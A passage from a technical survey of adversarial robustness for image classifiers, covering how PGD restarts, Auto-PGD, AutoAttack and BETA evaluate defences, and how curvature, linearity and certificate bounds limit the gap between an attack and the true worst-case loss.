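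If a uniformly random start had more than a 3 in 100,000 chance of reaching an outlying peak, at least one of the 100,000 starts would have reached it with a probability of over 95%. The experiment therefore bounds this chance, p, at about 3 in 100,000 for one picture and for uniformly random starts. A peak that required a start with the right sign in 20 pixels would still have escaped all 100,000 starts with a probability of 91%. The experiment also doesn't limit how high an unreached peak could be. Only five pictures were tested, and even if they had been drawn at random, finding no outliers on any of them would rule out, at 95% confidence, only that more than 45% of pictures have one.

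Final losses can cluster tightly even when they are far below the maximum, because averaging over many pixels reduces their spread. For example, the loss for a picture with 3,072 pixel values might be the average of the two-peak loss over those values. PGD would then climb separately in each pixel, and from a random start it would reach the high peak in about 5% of them, giving an average final loss of about 1.1. Over 100,000 starts, nearly all the final losses would lie between 1.06 and 1.14, at a huge number of different local maxima, while the loss at the best response is 3. A neural network does not treat its pixels separately, so this example does not predict how real networks behave, but it shows that a histogram of final losses cannot distinguish a cluster near the maximum from one far below it.

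Mądry and colleagues also varied the number of steps and starts over the MNIST test set, for their adversarially trained network at ε = 0.3. The accuracy fell as follows:

| PGD steps | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The strongest version takes fifty times as many gradients as the weakest and lowers the accuracy by a modest 3.9 percentage points. None of the other attacks tried on the network did better, which supports the conjecture for the attacks available in 2017. Restarts still made a difference on about 2.5% of the test pictures, where the 100-step attack failed from a single start but succeeded from at least one of twenty. When a picture is close to the point where the label changes, a small difference in final loss can determine whether the attack succeeds.

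### Logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training when a network's logits, the raw scores for each class, differ between a picture and its adversarial version. They reported state-of-the-art accuracy under targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to produce one particular wrong label. On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255, accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

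Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the evaluation code of Kannan and colleagues with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy fell significantly. Their own version of PGD, which ran for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attack's chosen label 98.6% of the time. Their plots show that the loss around some images was bumpier and had lower values close to the clean input. PGD therefore needed more steps to leave that region, but the network was no harder to fool once PGD had enough of them.

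Kannan and colleagues accepted the 0.6% result but said that their own figure of 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released, so the two figures do not strictly compare two attacks on one network. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) provide a cleaner comparison, using a network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under an attack with ten steps, 10.0% with 400 larger steps and 3.6% when they added 100 random starts.

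Mosbach and colleagues also studied two cheaper methods from the same work, which do without adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of pairs of ordinary pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. They trained these networks themselves and attacked 1,000 MNIST pictures at ε = 0.3:

| Network | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
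|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The small steps were ε/30, the usual setting for MNIST, and the large ones about two thirds of ε. For logit squeezing, the change in step size accounts for roughly half of the fall and the restarts for the rest. So on about a third of the pictures, a single start failed even though PGD could find a damaging perturbation from another start. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of all 10,000 starts on individual pictures for the network with clean logit pairing. On some pictures, only a few starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong label. The tight clusters of final losses that Mądry and colleagues saw are therefore not a general property of neural networks.

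The adversarially trained network lost only 7.2 percentage points of accuracy between the weakest attack and the strongest, which used two million gradient steps per picture. Restarts alone accounted for 4.7 of those points. On CIFAR-10, restarts reduced accuracy much less than longer runs did. At ε = 16/255, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.6% when the attack used 400 larger steps instead of ten, and then to 6.7% with 100 starts.

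Adversarial logit pairing failed in some settings but not all. On MNIST it did as well as adversarial training even under 10,000 starts, and on CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy when trained on clean images alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether its small advantages over adversarial training were real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss, and more restarts of the same attack could not have settled this.

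### Better starts and better steps

Uniformly random starts explore poorly because they differ greatly in their pixels but produce nearly the same network output. For example, if a score is linear in the pixels, with 3,072 weights of equal magnitude, uniform random noise in the ℓ∞ ball typically changes it by only 1/96 as much as an attacker could by choosing the right signs, since most of the random changes cancel.

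Output-diversified starts address this weakness. Before each run, the attacker draws a random positive or negative weight for every class and takes a few gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the network's scores. The attack then starts from the resulting perturbation. One run may therefore start where the score for "ship" is relatively high, and another where the score for "frog" is. The formula (1 − p)ᴿ still applies, but p is now the chance that a run from one of these starts succeeds. This chance is often higher than with uniform noise, but it is still unknown.

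The steps can be improved too, since the best fixed step size for PGD varies from network to network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size from the total number of steps and the progress so far. It works as follows:

1. The step size begins at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one, so that the search does not reverse abruptly.
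2. At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved last time.
4. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far.

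The long first stage explores the perturbation set, and the later stages refine the best candidate. In the two-peak example, plain sign steps of size 2 would go from 0 to −1 and then to the best response at 1. Auto-PGD's momentum, which carries over part of the previous move, would shorten the second step so that it ends at 0.25. Large steps can cross a valley, but whether they land on the side with the higher peak is still partly luck.

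Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD found more errors than the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with a mean accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on networks with misleading gradients, where constant steps of 2ε worked best.

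### A high loss and a wrong label

Even a search that finds the exact maximum of cross-entropy can miss a perturbation that causes an error, because the model may still predict the correct label at that maximum, as in the earlier example with four classes. This problem comes from the choice of objective and is separate from a weak search's failure to find the maximum.

Cross-entropy loss determines whether a prediction is correct only when the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, or above ln K, where K is the number of classes. Below ln 2, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is right. Above ln K, the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so another class must have a higher one and the prediction is wrong. With ten classes, a prediction with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can be right or wrong. With 1,000 classes, this ambiguous range extends to 6.91.

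*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem arises even for a linear classifier. The example classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input up to 0.8 in any direction, so the perturbation set is a disc.

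The perturbation (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy, 0.97. It lowers the correct score to 0.2, but both rival scores stay at 0, so the label does not change. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) gives a cross-entropy of only 0.92, but it changes the label because it raises the third score to 0.57 and lowers the correct one to 0.43. Restarts do not help here, because every run that reaches the maximum loss ends at (0, 0.8).

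The remedy is to attack one target class at a time. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the score of j minus the score of the correct class, then keeps the best result across the classes. In the linear example, each of these differences has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. The runs for different target classes also explore different parts of the perturbation set, much as diversified starts do, but by design rather than by chance. This takes K − 1 runs for K classes, which is nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet.

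A difference of scores still depends on their scale, although the labels do not. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference of scores. Their loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

(highest rival score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

This loss stays the same when all the scores are rescaled, and it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Under Auto-PGD, the 43 networks averaged 54.00% accuracy with cross-entropy and 48.53% with this loss. On these networks, changing the objective therefore exposed far more errors than changing the step-size rule.

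The 5.5-point difference cannot be attributed entirely to the mismatch between loss and error, because large scores also mask the gradient of cross-entropy, which makes the search harder. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network on which the computed gradient was exactly zero in nearly every pixel. PGD was largely ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant, which changed none of the network's decisions.

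### AutoAttack

Each of these attacks has its own weaknesses, so Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed test called AutoAttack. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail to change its label:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from a single start.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the logit-ratio loss, for 100 steps against each of nine target classes.
- A targeted version of FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again against nine classes.
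- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses 5,000 evaluations of the network and no gradients, so flat or misleading gradients do not affect it.

AutoAttack requires no settings from the user, which removes a common source of weak evaluations. Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 models from 35 published works. It gave a lower accuracy than the original evaluation for all but two models, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test that any new defence should pass, and do not claim that it finds every damaging perturbation.

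AutoAttack has since become the standard. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a framework for comparing fast adversarial training methods, calls RobustBench the most widely adopted benchmark of its kind. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 models in RobustBench's main category, CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%. Because the models differ in network design, training budget and use of synthetic images, a higher rank does not show that one training method is better than another.

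Designers can tune a defence, knowingly or not, until it passes a fixed test. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to submit results from attacks designed for a particular model, especially when there are signs that AutoAttack has overestimated the model's robustness.

Comparing many attacks can still miss the worst perturbation. AttackBench, the ranking system in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), scores each attack by how close its results come to the best results of all the attacks tested, over a range of perturbation sizes. This identifies the weaker attacks, but an attack with a perfect score could still have a large search gap, because perturbations that every attack misses don't affect the score.

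### Different objectives for attacker and defender

The mismatch between loss and error affects training as well as testing. In Mądry and colleagues' objective, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises, which makes training a zero-sum game. Robey and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. The quantity that matters is the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This error is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot optimise it directly and training uses cross-entropy instead.

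With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper limit on the error. This makes it a sensible objective for the defender, because pushing an upper limit down to zero forces the error down too. The attacker has no such assurance, since raising an upper limit need not raise the quantity below it. Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ],

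where δ* maximises, over the perturbation set, the highest rival score minus the correct score. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but at a perturbation chosen to cause an error. Robey and colleagues prove that if this highest difference is positive, δ* changes the label, and that otherwise no allowed perturbation does.

The proof assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum. For a ReLU network, finding it is NP-hard, as finding the smallest margin was, because the two quantities differ only in sign. The new formulation therefore removes the mismatch but not the search gap.

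Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), approximates δ* by gradient ascent on the score difference for each wrong class separately. The version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* starts the run for each class at a random point in the perturbation set. Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, using 30 steps and one start. Accuracies under BETA were 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times faster on average.

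BETA's performance is probably due mostly to attacking one class at a time, rather than to anything specific to BETA. Targeted Auto-PGD, with the same 30 steps and single start, matched BETA on one of the nine models and did slightly better on the other eight. BETA's close agreement with AutoAttack also doesn't show that either attack is near the true worst case, because both rely heavily on gradients and on targeting one class at a time, and so may well miss the same perturbations.

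Robey and colleagues also used BETA in training, on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10. They compared the checkpoint that did best on held-out data with the network at the end of training. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of their test attacks found:

| Attack used in training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 44.32% | 44.12% |

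The best checkpoints from BETA and PGD training differ by less than a point. BETA has a clear advantage at the end of training, because the network trained with PGD shows robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test pictures peaks and then falls as training continues. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the use of cross-entropy in the attack. Their result fits this explanation, but BETA also runs nine searches for each picture where PGD runs one, which could also contribute to the difference. Training with nine PGD restarts would have helped to separate the two effects.

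Auto-PGD found more errors than a ten-step BETA attack on each of three networks trained with 5, 10 and 20 steps of BETA. The difference was largest for the network trained with 20 steps, whose accuracy was 46.91% under BETA and 45.27% under Auto-PGD. Testing these networks only with the attack used to train them would have overstated their robustness.

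## Assumptions under which the gap can be bounded

Restarts and better steps strengthen a search, but they do not bound how much loss it may have missed. Such a bound requires some knowledge of the loss at points the search never visited. An assumption about the shape of the loss can sometimes be used to prove that a stationary point is close to the best response. Strong assumptions give good bounds but fail for most networks. Weaker assumptions hold more widely, but the constants in their bounds are often too large to be useful or too hard to compute.

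### Concavity

If the loss f is concave over the perturbation set, its graph lies below every one of its tangent planes. For a search that has reached x, and a best response x*, this gives

f(x*) ≤ f(x) + ⟨x* − x, ∇f(x)⟩ ≤ f(x) + c(x).

The second inequality follows from the definition of the Frank-Wolfe gap c(x), so the search gap is at most c. If an attack ended at a loss of 2 with c = 0.1, no allowed perturbation could have a loss above 2.1.

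Strong concavity also bounds the distance between x and the best response x*. A function is μ-strongly concave if it falls below its tangent planes by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. Applying this at both x and x* shows that they are at most √(c/μ) apart. This bound helps in training because the parameter update depends on the perturbation itself as well as on its loss.

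Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, use strong concavity to prove that the training method YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") converges. YOPO saves time by recomputing only the first layer's part of the gradient in most attack steps. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, their bound on the squared gradient at the best point the attack finds shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/L with each step, down to a remainder caused by the outdated gradients. When no gradients are outdated, the bound goes to zero, which can be correct only if the gradient is zero at the best response. It generally isn't zero when the best response lies on the boundary of the perturbation set.

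Networks with ReLUs cannot satisfy strong concavity. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the scores are linear in the input, so the cross-entropy loss is convex in the input and cannot be strongly concave. Even a linear classifier with the logistic loss can violate the bound. For the earlier classifier with w = (3, −2) and ε = 0.1, and an input with a margin of 0.2, c is 0.23 at the clean input, but the loss at the best response is 0.26 higher than at the clean input. The best response is still easy to find in this case, despite the convex loss, because the margin is linear in the input.

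Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima in the perturbation set on the networks they examined. A strongly concave function has only one, so those networks were not strongly concave, although smooth networks could be in principle.

### Bounded curvature

A weaker assumption limits how sharply the loss can bend. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit of Euclidean distance. The loss can then rise above a tangent plane by at most β/2 times the squared distance, and the previous argument gives

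search gap ≤ c(x) + (β/2)‖x* − x‖².

The distance to the best response is unknown, but it cannot exceed the diameter of the perturbation set. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the diameter is 3.48, so the search gap is at most c + 6.05β. With β = 1, a search that reached an exactly stationary point could still fall short of the maximum loss by 6.05, whereas a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 requires β below 0.017, even with c = 0.

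It is better to apply the bound at the clean input, because it lies at the centre of the perturbation set and no allowed input is more than 1.74 away. FGSM raises the loss by at least c(x₀) − 1.51β, and no perturbation raises it by more than c(x₀) + 1.51β. FGSM's search gap is therefore at most 3.02β, whatever the value of c(x₀). The same guarantee holds for any attack that includes the FGSM perturbation among those it tries and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

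Steep slopes can improve the result further. Suppose the search ends at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball where every pixel has moved the full ε in the direction of its slope gⱼ. Moving pixel j back by a distance t changes the loss by at most

−|gⱼ|t + (β/2)t².

Since t is at most 2ε, this expression is never positive if |gⱼ| ≥ βε. If every pixel meets this condition, the corner is an exact best response. Each pixel that fails it can add at most 2ε(βε − |gⱼ|) to the search gap, and when all the slopes are zero, these maximum amounts total 6.05β, as before.

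For a ReLU network there is usually no finite β, because the slope jumps at each kink. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation makes β finite, but the closer the approximation, the larger β becomes. Similarly, slightly rounding the corners of the two-peak example gives it a finite but very large β. At the lower peak, c is zero, the search gap is 2 and the best response is 1.2 away, so β must be at least 2.8 for the bound to hold. The sharp bends make it far larger.

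### Proving a curvature bound

Using any of this as a proof requires a value of β that is certain to be large enough. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives such values for networks with smooth activation functions and uses them to compute certificates. Singla and Feizi work with the margin h(x), the score of the correct class minus that of one other class, and let the attacker change the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ.

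Let K be a number such that h nowhere curves downwards by more than K. Singla and Feizi add a bowl-shaped term to the margin and minimise over all inputs, including those outside the ball:

d(η) = min over x of [ h(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²) ].

Inside the ball the added term is zero or negative, so for any η ≥ 0, d(η) is at most the smallest margin in the ball. A positive d(η) therefore proves that no allowed perturbation makes the rival's score exceed the correct one. When η is at least K, the added term's upward curvature offsets any downward curvature of h, so the whole expression is convex and gradient descent can find its minimum.

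The method can also find the best response exactly. If the minimising input lies at distance exactly ρ, the added term is zero and the margin there equals the lower bound. No allowed input can have a smaller margin, so this input is the worst case. Anyone can check this condition once the search has finished.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the lower bound depends on K. Let h(δ) = 1 − 0.3δ − 0.5δ² with ρ = 0.5. The worst perturbation is δ = 0.5, where the margin is 0.725, so the input is robust. The true downward curvature is 1. If one can prove K = 1.5, then η = 1.6 is allowed and gives the exact answer, 0.725. If one can prove only K = 10, the best available lower bound is −0.255, which does not rule out a change of label.

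The quality of K depends on the network's depth. The second derivative of a score is a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Each term combines the curvature of that layer's activation function, the layer's effect on the score, and the square of the layer's sensitivity to the input. With a single hidden layer, only the activation's curvature varies with the input, and Singla and Feizi bound it separately for each unit. In deeper networks, the sensitivities vary too. Singla and Feizi bound them by multiplying, across layers, the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector and the steepest slope of the activation function.

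This product is computed as if every unit were at its steepest slope and every layer stretched most in the direction that the previous layer had stretched most. Trained networks rarely come close to this worst case. The product is also squared, so a layer that makes it too large by a factor of two makes the square too large by a factor of four.

The loosening is severe even at four layers. Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, with and without a penalty on the curvature bound. They then counted the inputs for which the method provably found the worst perturbation within ρ = 0.5:

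| Layers | Training | Accuracy | Worst perturbation proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 98.77% | 5.05% |
| 2 | Curvature penalty | 98.30% | 100% |
| 3 | Standard | 98.52% | 0% |
| 3 | Curvature penalty | 97.60% | 100% |
| 4 | Standard | 98.22% | 0% |
| 4 | Curvature penalty | 95.24% | 100% |

For networks with standard training, the average certified distance fell from 0.485 with two layers to 0.069 with three and 0.005 with four. The average distance certified by CROWN, which uses bounds on slopes instead of curvature, fell much less over the same range, from 0.284 to 0.195. So most of the decline comes from the curvature bound rather than from the networks becoming easier to attack. With a small curvature penalty, the average certified distance was above 1 for both three and four layers.

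The 100% figures are impressive because these are exact solutions to a non-convex inner maximisation, but their scope is narrow. Unless Singla and Feizi state otherwise, the rival is the class with the second-highest score, and a complete answer would also have to cover the other eight classes. The perturbation ball is also small. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 has ε = 0.018, while attacks on MNIST usually use 0.3. Singla and Feizi leave CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow, fully connected networks perform poorly on it.

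Bounding the curvature only near the input raised the certified accuracy of the two-layer network with standard training from 54.17% to 58.06%. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi found no significant improvement.

### Charging the attacker for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, build a similar bowl into the training objective. Their attacker may move the input any distance, but pays for it:

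φ(x₀) = max over z of [ f(z) − γ‖z − x₀‖² ].

The penalty lowers the curvature by 2γ in every direction. If the gradient of f changes by at most β per unit of distance, the expression in brackets is strongly concave once γ exceeds β/2. Sinha and colleagues use the condition γ > β, which also covers other cost functions. Gradient ascent then converges quickly to the only maximum, so the search gap for this penalised problem can be made as small as desired. Seidman and colleagues cite this work to justify assuming a strongly concave loss, but it establishes strong concavity only for the penalised loss.

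The penalised maximum φ(x₀) also limits the loss under an ordinary attack. For any z whose squared distance from x₀ is at most ρ, the loss f(z) is at most φ(x₀) + γρ, because the penalty at z is at most γρ. Averaging this bound over a test set gives a certified upper bound on the average loss under such attacks on that set.

This certificate holds for any attacker that moves inputs by squared distances averaging at most ρ, so the attacker may leave some inputs alone and move others farther than a fixed ball around each input would allow. If ρ is 1, for example, the attacker could move a quarter of the inputs by a distance of 2 and the rest not at all. Sinha and colleagues show that, with high probability, the guarantee extends from the sample to the population it came from, but they acknowledge that the extra error term may be too large for security-critical use.

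The need for a large γ limits the guarantee to small perturbations. The certificate is at least f(x₀) + γρ, because the attacker can stay at x₀ without penalty. Covering the ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 requires ρ = 3.02, the squared distance from x₀ to a corner. With γ above β/2, the certificate is at least 1.51β above the clean loss. A smaller γ would reduce this excess, but the inner problem might no longer be concave.

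Sinha and colleagues ran into this limit on MNIST. They trained a network with exponential linear units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs, and at γ = 0.37 the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they halved γ to train against larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for over 10% of the data, and they describe their method in this range as a heuristic, like the other training methods. It matched or beat those methods against imperceptible perturbations but did worse against large ones.

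Even the 98% figure may not be proven. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that computes the second derivatives at each training point, but the penalised attacker can move away from that point to where the curvature may be different.

The guarantee requires a loss whose gradient changes gradually, so it does not cover ReLU networks. It also does not cover penalties based on the ℓ∞ distance. That distance depends only on the pixel that changes most, so smaller changes to other pixels do not affect it, and the penalty adds no curvature in those directions. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for this case.

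### Local linearity

FGSM is exact when the loss is a straight line across the perturbation set, so one can also ask how far the loss departs from a straight line. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures this by the largest error of the straight-line approximation at the clean input:

λ = max over δ in S of | f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀) − ⟨δ, ∇f(x₀)⟩ |.

The change in the loss under any allowed perturbation is then at most |⟨δ, ∇f(x₀)⟩| + λ. For an ℓ∞ ball, it follows that the worst-case loss is at most

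f(x₀) + ε‖∇f(x₀)‖₁ + λ.

The search gap of FGSM is at most 2λ, by the same argument that gave 3.02β. A curvature limit implies that λ is at most 1.51β, but λ can also be small for a network with slight kinks. Local linearity is therefore the weaker assumption, and it is more realistic for ReLU networks.

However, λ is itself a maximum over the perturbation set, usually of a non-concave function. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* estimates it with 50 steps of PGD, which can underestimate the maximum but not overestimate it. The "upper bound" computed from this estimate can therefore be lower than the true worst-case loss.

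In the two-peak example, the straight-line approximation at the clean input is exact from δ = −0.2 to δ = 0.9. Its largest error is 3.09, at the high peak, which gives a valid upper bound of 4.82 on the worst-case loss of 3. But a gradient search for λ that starts at the clean input never moves, because both the error and its slope are zero there. The search would give a bound of 1.73, well below the true worst-case loss. A search from a single uniformly random start would fail in the same way 55% of the time.

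Robust training seems to make the loss closer to linear. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* reports that the estimated λ falls as training uses stronger attacks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses a related measure to compare ImageNet models on 10,000 validation images. The measure is the squared difference between the loss at a point on the line between two random perturbations of an image and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at those perturbations. Its average was about two orders of magnitude lower for robustly trained models than for ordinary ones. For an adversarially trained model, the average was 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.003 in the loss.

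That number is small, but it is an average over random perturbations, whose effects on the scores mostly cancel out. A narrow peak that only carefully chosen perturbations can reach would barely change it. The standard deviation across measurements was also about six times the average, so some departures were much larger than the typical one. The measure is useful for comparing models and may help training as a penalty, but it does not bound the search gap. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a linearity error as such a penalty to prevent a sudden failure of single-step adversarial training.

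### Very small perturbation sets

Any smooth loss looks straight from close enough. When ε shrinks, the gain that the straight-line approximation predicts shrinks in proportion to ε, but the error due to curvature shrinks in proportion to ε². With d pixels, FGSM's search gap is at most βε²d, so a gap of at most τ is certain if

ε ≤ √(τ / (βd)).

For a CIFAR-10 image with β = 1 and τ = 0.1, the limit is about 1.5/255, less than a fifth of the usual 8/255. Reducing β by a factor of four would only double the limit.

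A more accurate approximation could allow a larger ε. A second-order Taylor expansion includes the curvature at the clean input, and its error shrinks in proportion to ε³ if the curvature changes gradually. But the attacker must then maximise a quadratic function over the perturbation set, which is tractable for a Euclidean ball but NP-hard in general for the more usual ℓ∞ ball.

*Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) applies the idea to the whole training problem. It replaces the loss with a Taylor expansion in the perturbation and bounds the resulting error in the gradient for the outer minimisation. The zeroth-order expansion ignores the perturbation, which amounts to ordinary training. Its gradient error is at most μD, where D is the diameter of the perturbation set and μ (here not the constant of strong concavity) bounds how fast the parameter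 gradient changes with the input. The error is therefore at most τ if D ≤ τ/μ. With the CIFAR-10 diameter of 3.48 and τ = 0.1, this condition requires μ to be at most about 0.03.

Under a guarantee of this kind, parameters that are nearly stationary for the approximate training problem are also nearly stationary for the true one. The robust loss at those parameters may still be high.

### A proof for two-layer networks

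All these bounds assume something about the loss that one would have to check for each network. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, instead fix the type of network and prove a guarantee for PGD itself. They say that, to their knowledge, it is the first such guarantee. Earlier proofs that adversarial training converges did not analyze the attack.

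The network has one hidden layer of m units and separates two classes. Each unit applies a leaky ReLU, max(αz, z), which has slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope α for negative ones. Training adjusts the hidden weights W, while the output weights stay fixed at +κ or −κ. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ν.

Mianjy and Arora change the loss that the attacker maximises. For a margin z, they replace the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with its reflection, −ln(1 + eᶻ). Both fall as the margin rises, so the same perturbation maximises both. But the reflected loss is concave in the margin, which removes the difficulty seen earlier with the linear classifier. It also avoids the flat gradients that large scores cause in cross-entropy, because its slope is proportional to the probability of the correct class and stays large until the attack succeeds.

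The difference can be large. Mianjy and Arora used standard training to teach a two-layer ReLU network to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, then attacked it with ν = 2. Its error rate was 0.3% under PGD with the logistic loss and 25.6% with the reflected loss, so the first attack alone would have made the network look almost perfectly robust. For FGSM the two losses gave identical error rates, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, which are the same for both. Reflection also made little difference when they used it to train a deep network on CIFAR-10. With ε = 8/255 and 16 attack steps, accuracy under PGD was 48.8% with reflection and 48.9% without.

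The theorem applies when a sufficiently strong attack exists. Rescale the hidden weights so that their squares add up to 1, which does not change any label. A perturbation is β-effective if it brings the margin of the rescaled network down to −β or lower. (This β is unrelated to curvature.) Suppose there is a β-effective perturbation δ* with

β ≥ 2ν(1 − α)κ√m.

Let p(δ) be the probability that the original network gives the wrong class under δ. Then T steps of PGD, with a step size η of at most 1/(κ²m‖W‖²), find a perturbation δ̂ such that

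p(δ*) ≤ 2p(δ̂) + 4ν²/(ηT).

With enough steps, PGD therefore reaches at least about half the wrong-class probability of any effective attack. If κ = 1/√m, ν = 2 and ‖W‖ = 10, for example, the last term falls below 0.1 only after 16,000 steps.

The theorem guarantees only half of p(δ*), which may not be enough to change the label. Since p(δ*) is less than 1, the guaranteed value of p(δ̂) is below one half, and the label may still be correct at that value. A stronger inequality in the proof implies that PGD does change the label, given enough steps, if the original network's margin at δ* is below about −1.76.

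When α is below 1/2, the minimum on β limits the theorem to inputs that the network already gets wrong without an attack. The proof shows that the score of the rescaled network changes by at most κ√m per unit of distance, so an attack of size ν lowers the margin by at most νκ√m. If the network labels the clean input correctly, the margin starts at zero or above and cannot fall below −νκ√m. But the theorem requires a margin of −2ν(1 − α)κ√m or lower. Both can hold only if α is at least 1/2, which makes the leaky ReLU fairly close to a straight line. Practitioners often use a much smaller α, about 0.01.

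Mianjy and Arora note that their guarantee extends to any β above zero if κ is small enough. The restriction remains, because a smaller κ shrinks every score in the same proportion and leaves the condition on α unchanged. They leave the case β = 0 open for non-linear networks. They explain that PGD only approximates the best response in finite time, so the number of steps needed to find an attack that barely changes the label can grow without limit.

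They also prove a result about the whole of training, under the strong assumption that some linear classifier with weights of length 1 separates the two classes with a margin of at least γ (here a property of the data, not a penalty), where γ is larger than ν. Adversarial training with the reflected attack then produces a network for which the share of inputs with a β-effective attack is arbitrarily small, under the same minimum on β. This holds for any number of hidden units and any bounded starting weights. The bound on the number of training steps grows roughly as 1/(γ − ν)², so it is about a hundred times as large for an attack size of 90% of the margin as for a very small one.

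Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that data like these do not require a neural network, because a linear classifier could already be robust on them. When α = 1, the network is linear, the minimum on β disappears, and the guarantee covers every successful attack. A single gradient step of length ν then finds the best response.

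## Certificates: bounding the worst case from above

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The assumptions in the last section can give an upper bound, but for most networks they are false or too hard to check. A certificate is an upper bound computed directly from the network's weights, so it doesn't need those assumptions.

Suppose an attack reaches a loss of A and a certificate proves that no allowed perturbation has a loss above U. The worst-case loss lies between the two, so

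search gap ≤ U − A.

This holds for any attack, whatever its search method. In the two-peak example, PGD stopped at a loss of 1. A certificate of 3.2 would prove that its search gap is at most 2.2, close to the true value of 2. A certificate of 10 would also be valid, but it would only prove that the gap is at most 9. The difference U − A is the search gap plus the looseness of the certificate, and U and A alone are not enough to determine how much comes from each.

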